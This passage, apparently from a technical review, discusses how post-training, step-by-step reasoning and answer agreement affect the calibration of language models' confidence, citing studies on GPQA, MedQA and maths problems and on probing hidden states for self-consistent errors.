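The theorem describes a base model, one trained only to predict text. Chatbots also go through post-training, in which developers reward the answers that people or automatic graders prefer. OpenAI's 2023 figures for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice options were close to how often those options were correct before reinforcement learning, and further off afterwards.

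Rewarding correct answers could erase useful information, for the reason Wagner and Abend give with their coin example. If a base model gives 1937 a probability of 0.65 and 1936 a probability of 0.35, enough training of this kind would push the probability of 1937 close to 1. Nearly every sample would then be 1937, and the original 0.65 could no longer be recovered from the output. Ding suggests this as a possible reason why GPT-4.1 gave more consistent answers than GPT-4.1 mini without being more accurate, but did not test it, and the two models also differ in other ways.

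Reasoning before the answer can make the answer's tokens nearly certain whether or not the answer is right, as in the maths tests of Ma and colleagues. Sampling the whole reasoning again avoids this. When participants in Ding's study asked GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step on GPQA, its majority answer was right 58% of the time instead of 52%, and the average calibration gap of its agreement score fell from 0.30 to 0.22. Among questions with at least 80% agreement, the error rate fell from 39% to 28%. On a second set of questions, taken from maths competitions, the correlation between agreement and correctness rose only slightly.

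Averaging token probabilities over a response that includes reasoning can be misleading. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the average log probability had an AUROC of 40 over all the MedQA questions, so wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. For unanimous answers alone, the AUROC was 68. The score may have partly reflected which questions went to further rounds of retrieval and discussion, since these rounds add text to the prompt.

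HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a model of the same size trained for medical reasoning, was wrong on 6.2% of its unanimous MedQA answers, compared with 13.4% for Qwen3-8B. Its medical training could explain the difference just as well as its reasoning.

Developers who want to save computation sometimes interrupt a model's reasoning, ask for an answer several times, and stop if the answers agree. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) examined 134 cases in which a small reasoning model, when interrupted, repeatedly gave the same wrong answer to a maths problem. Two people independently classified each case. The model had settled on the wrong value in only 24.6% of cases and had not yet reached any conclusion in 56.7%. In the rest, the format of the question had produced the answer. Two differently worded requests got the same answer only 45% of the time early in the reasoning, compared with 87% near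 the end. Agreement partway through is therefore partly an effect of repeating the same request.

Some of the lost information remains inside the network. Tan and colleagues found that probes of hidden states detected self-consistent errors better than token probabilities did. Liang and colleagues describe a maths question on which all the samples from a very small model gave the same wrong answer, but the hidden state was still close to the direction associated with uncertainty.
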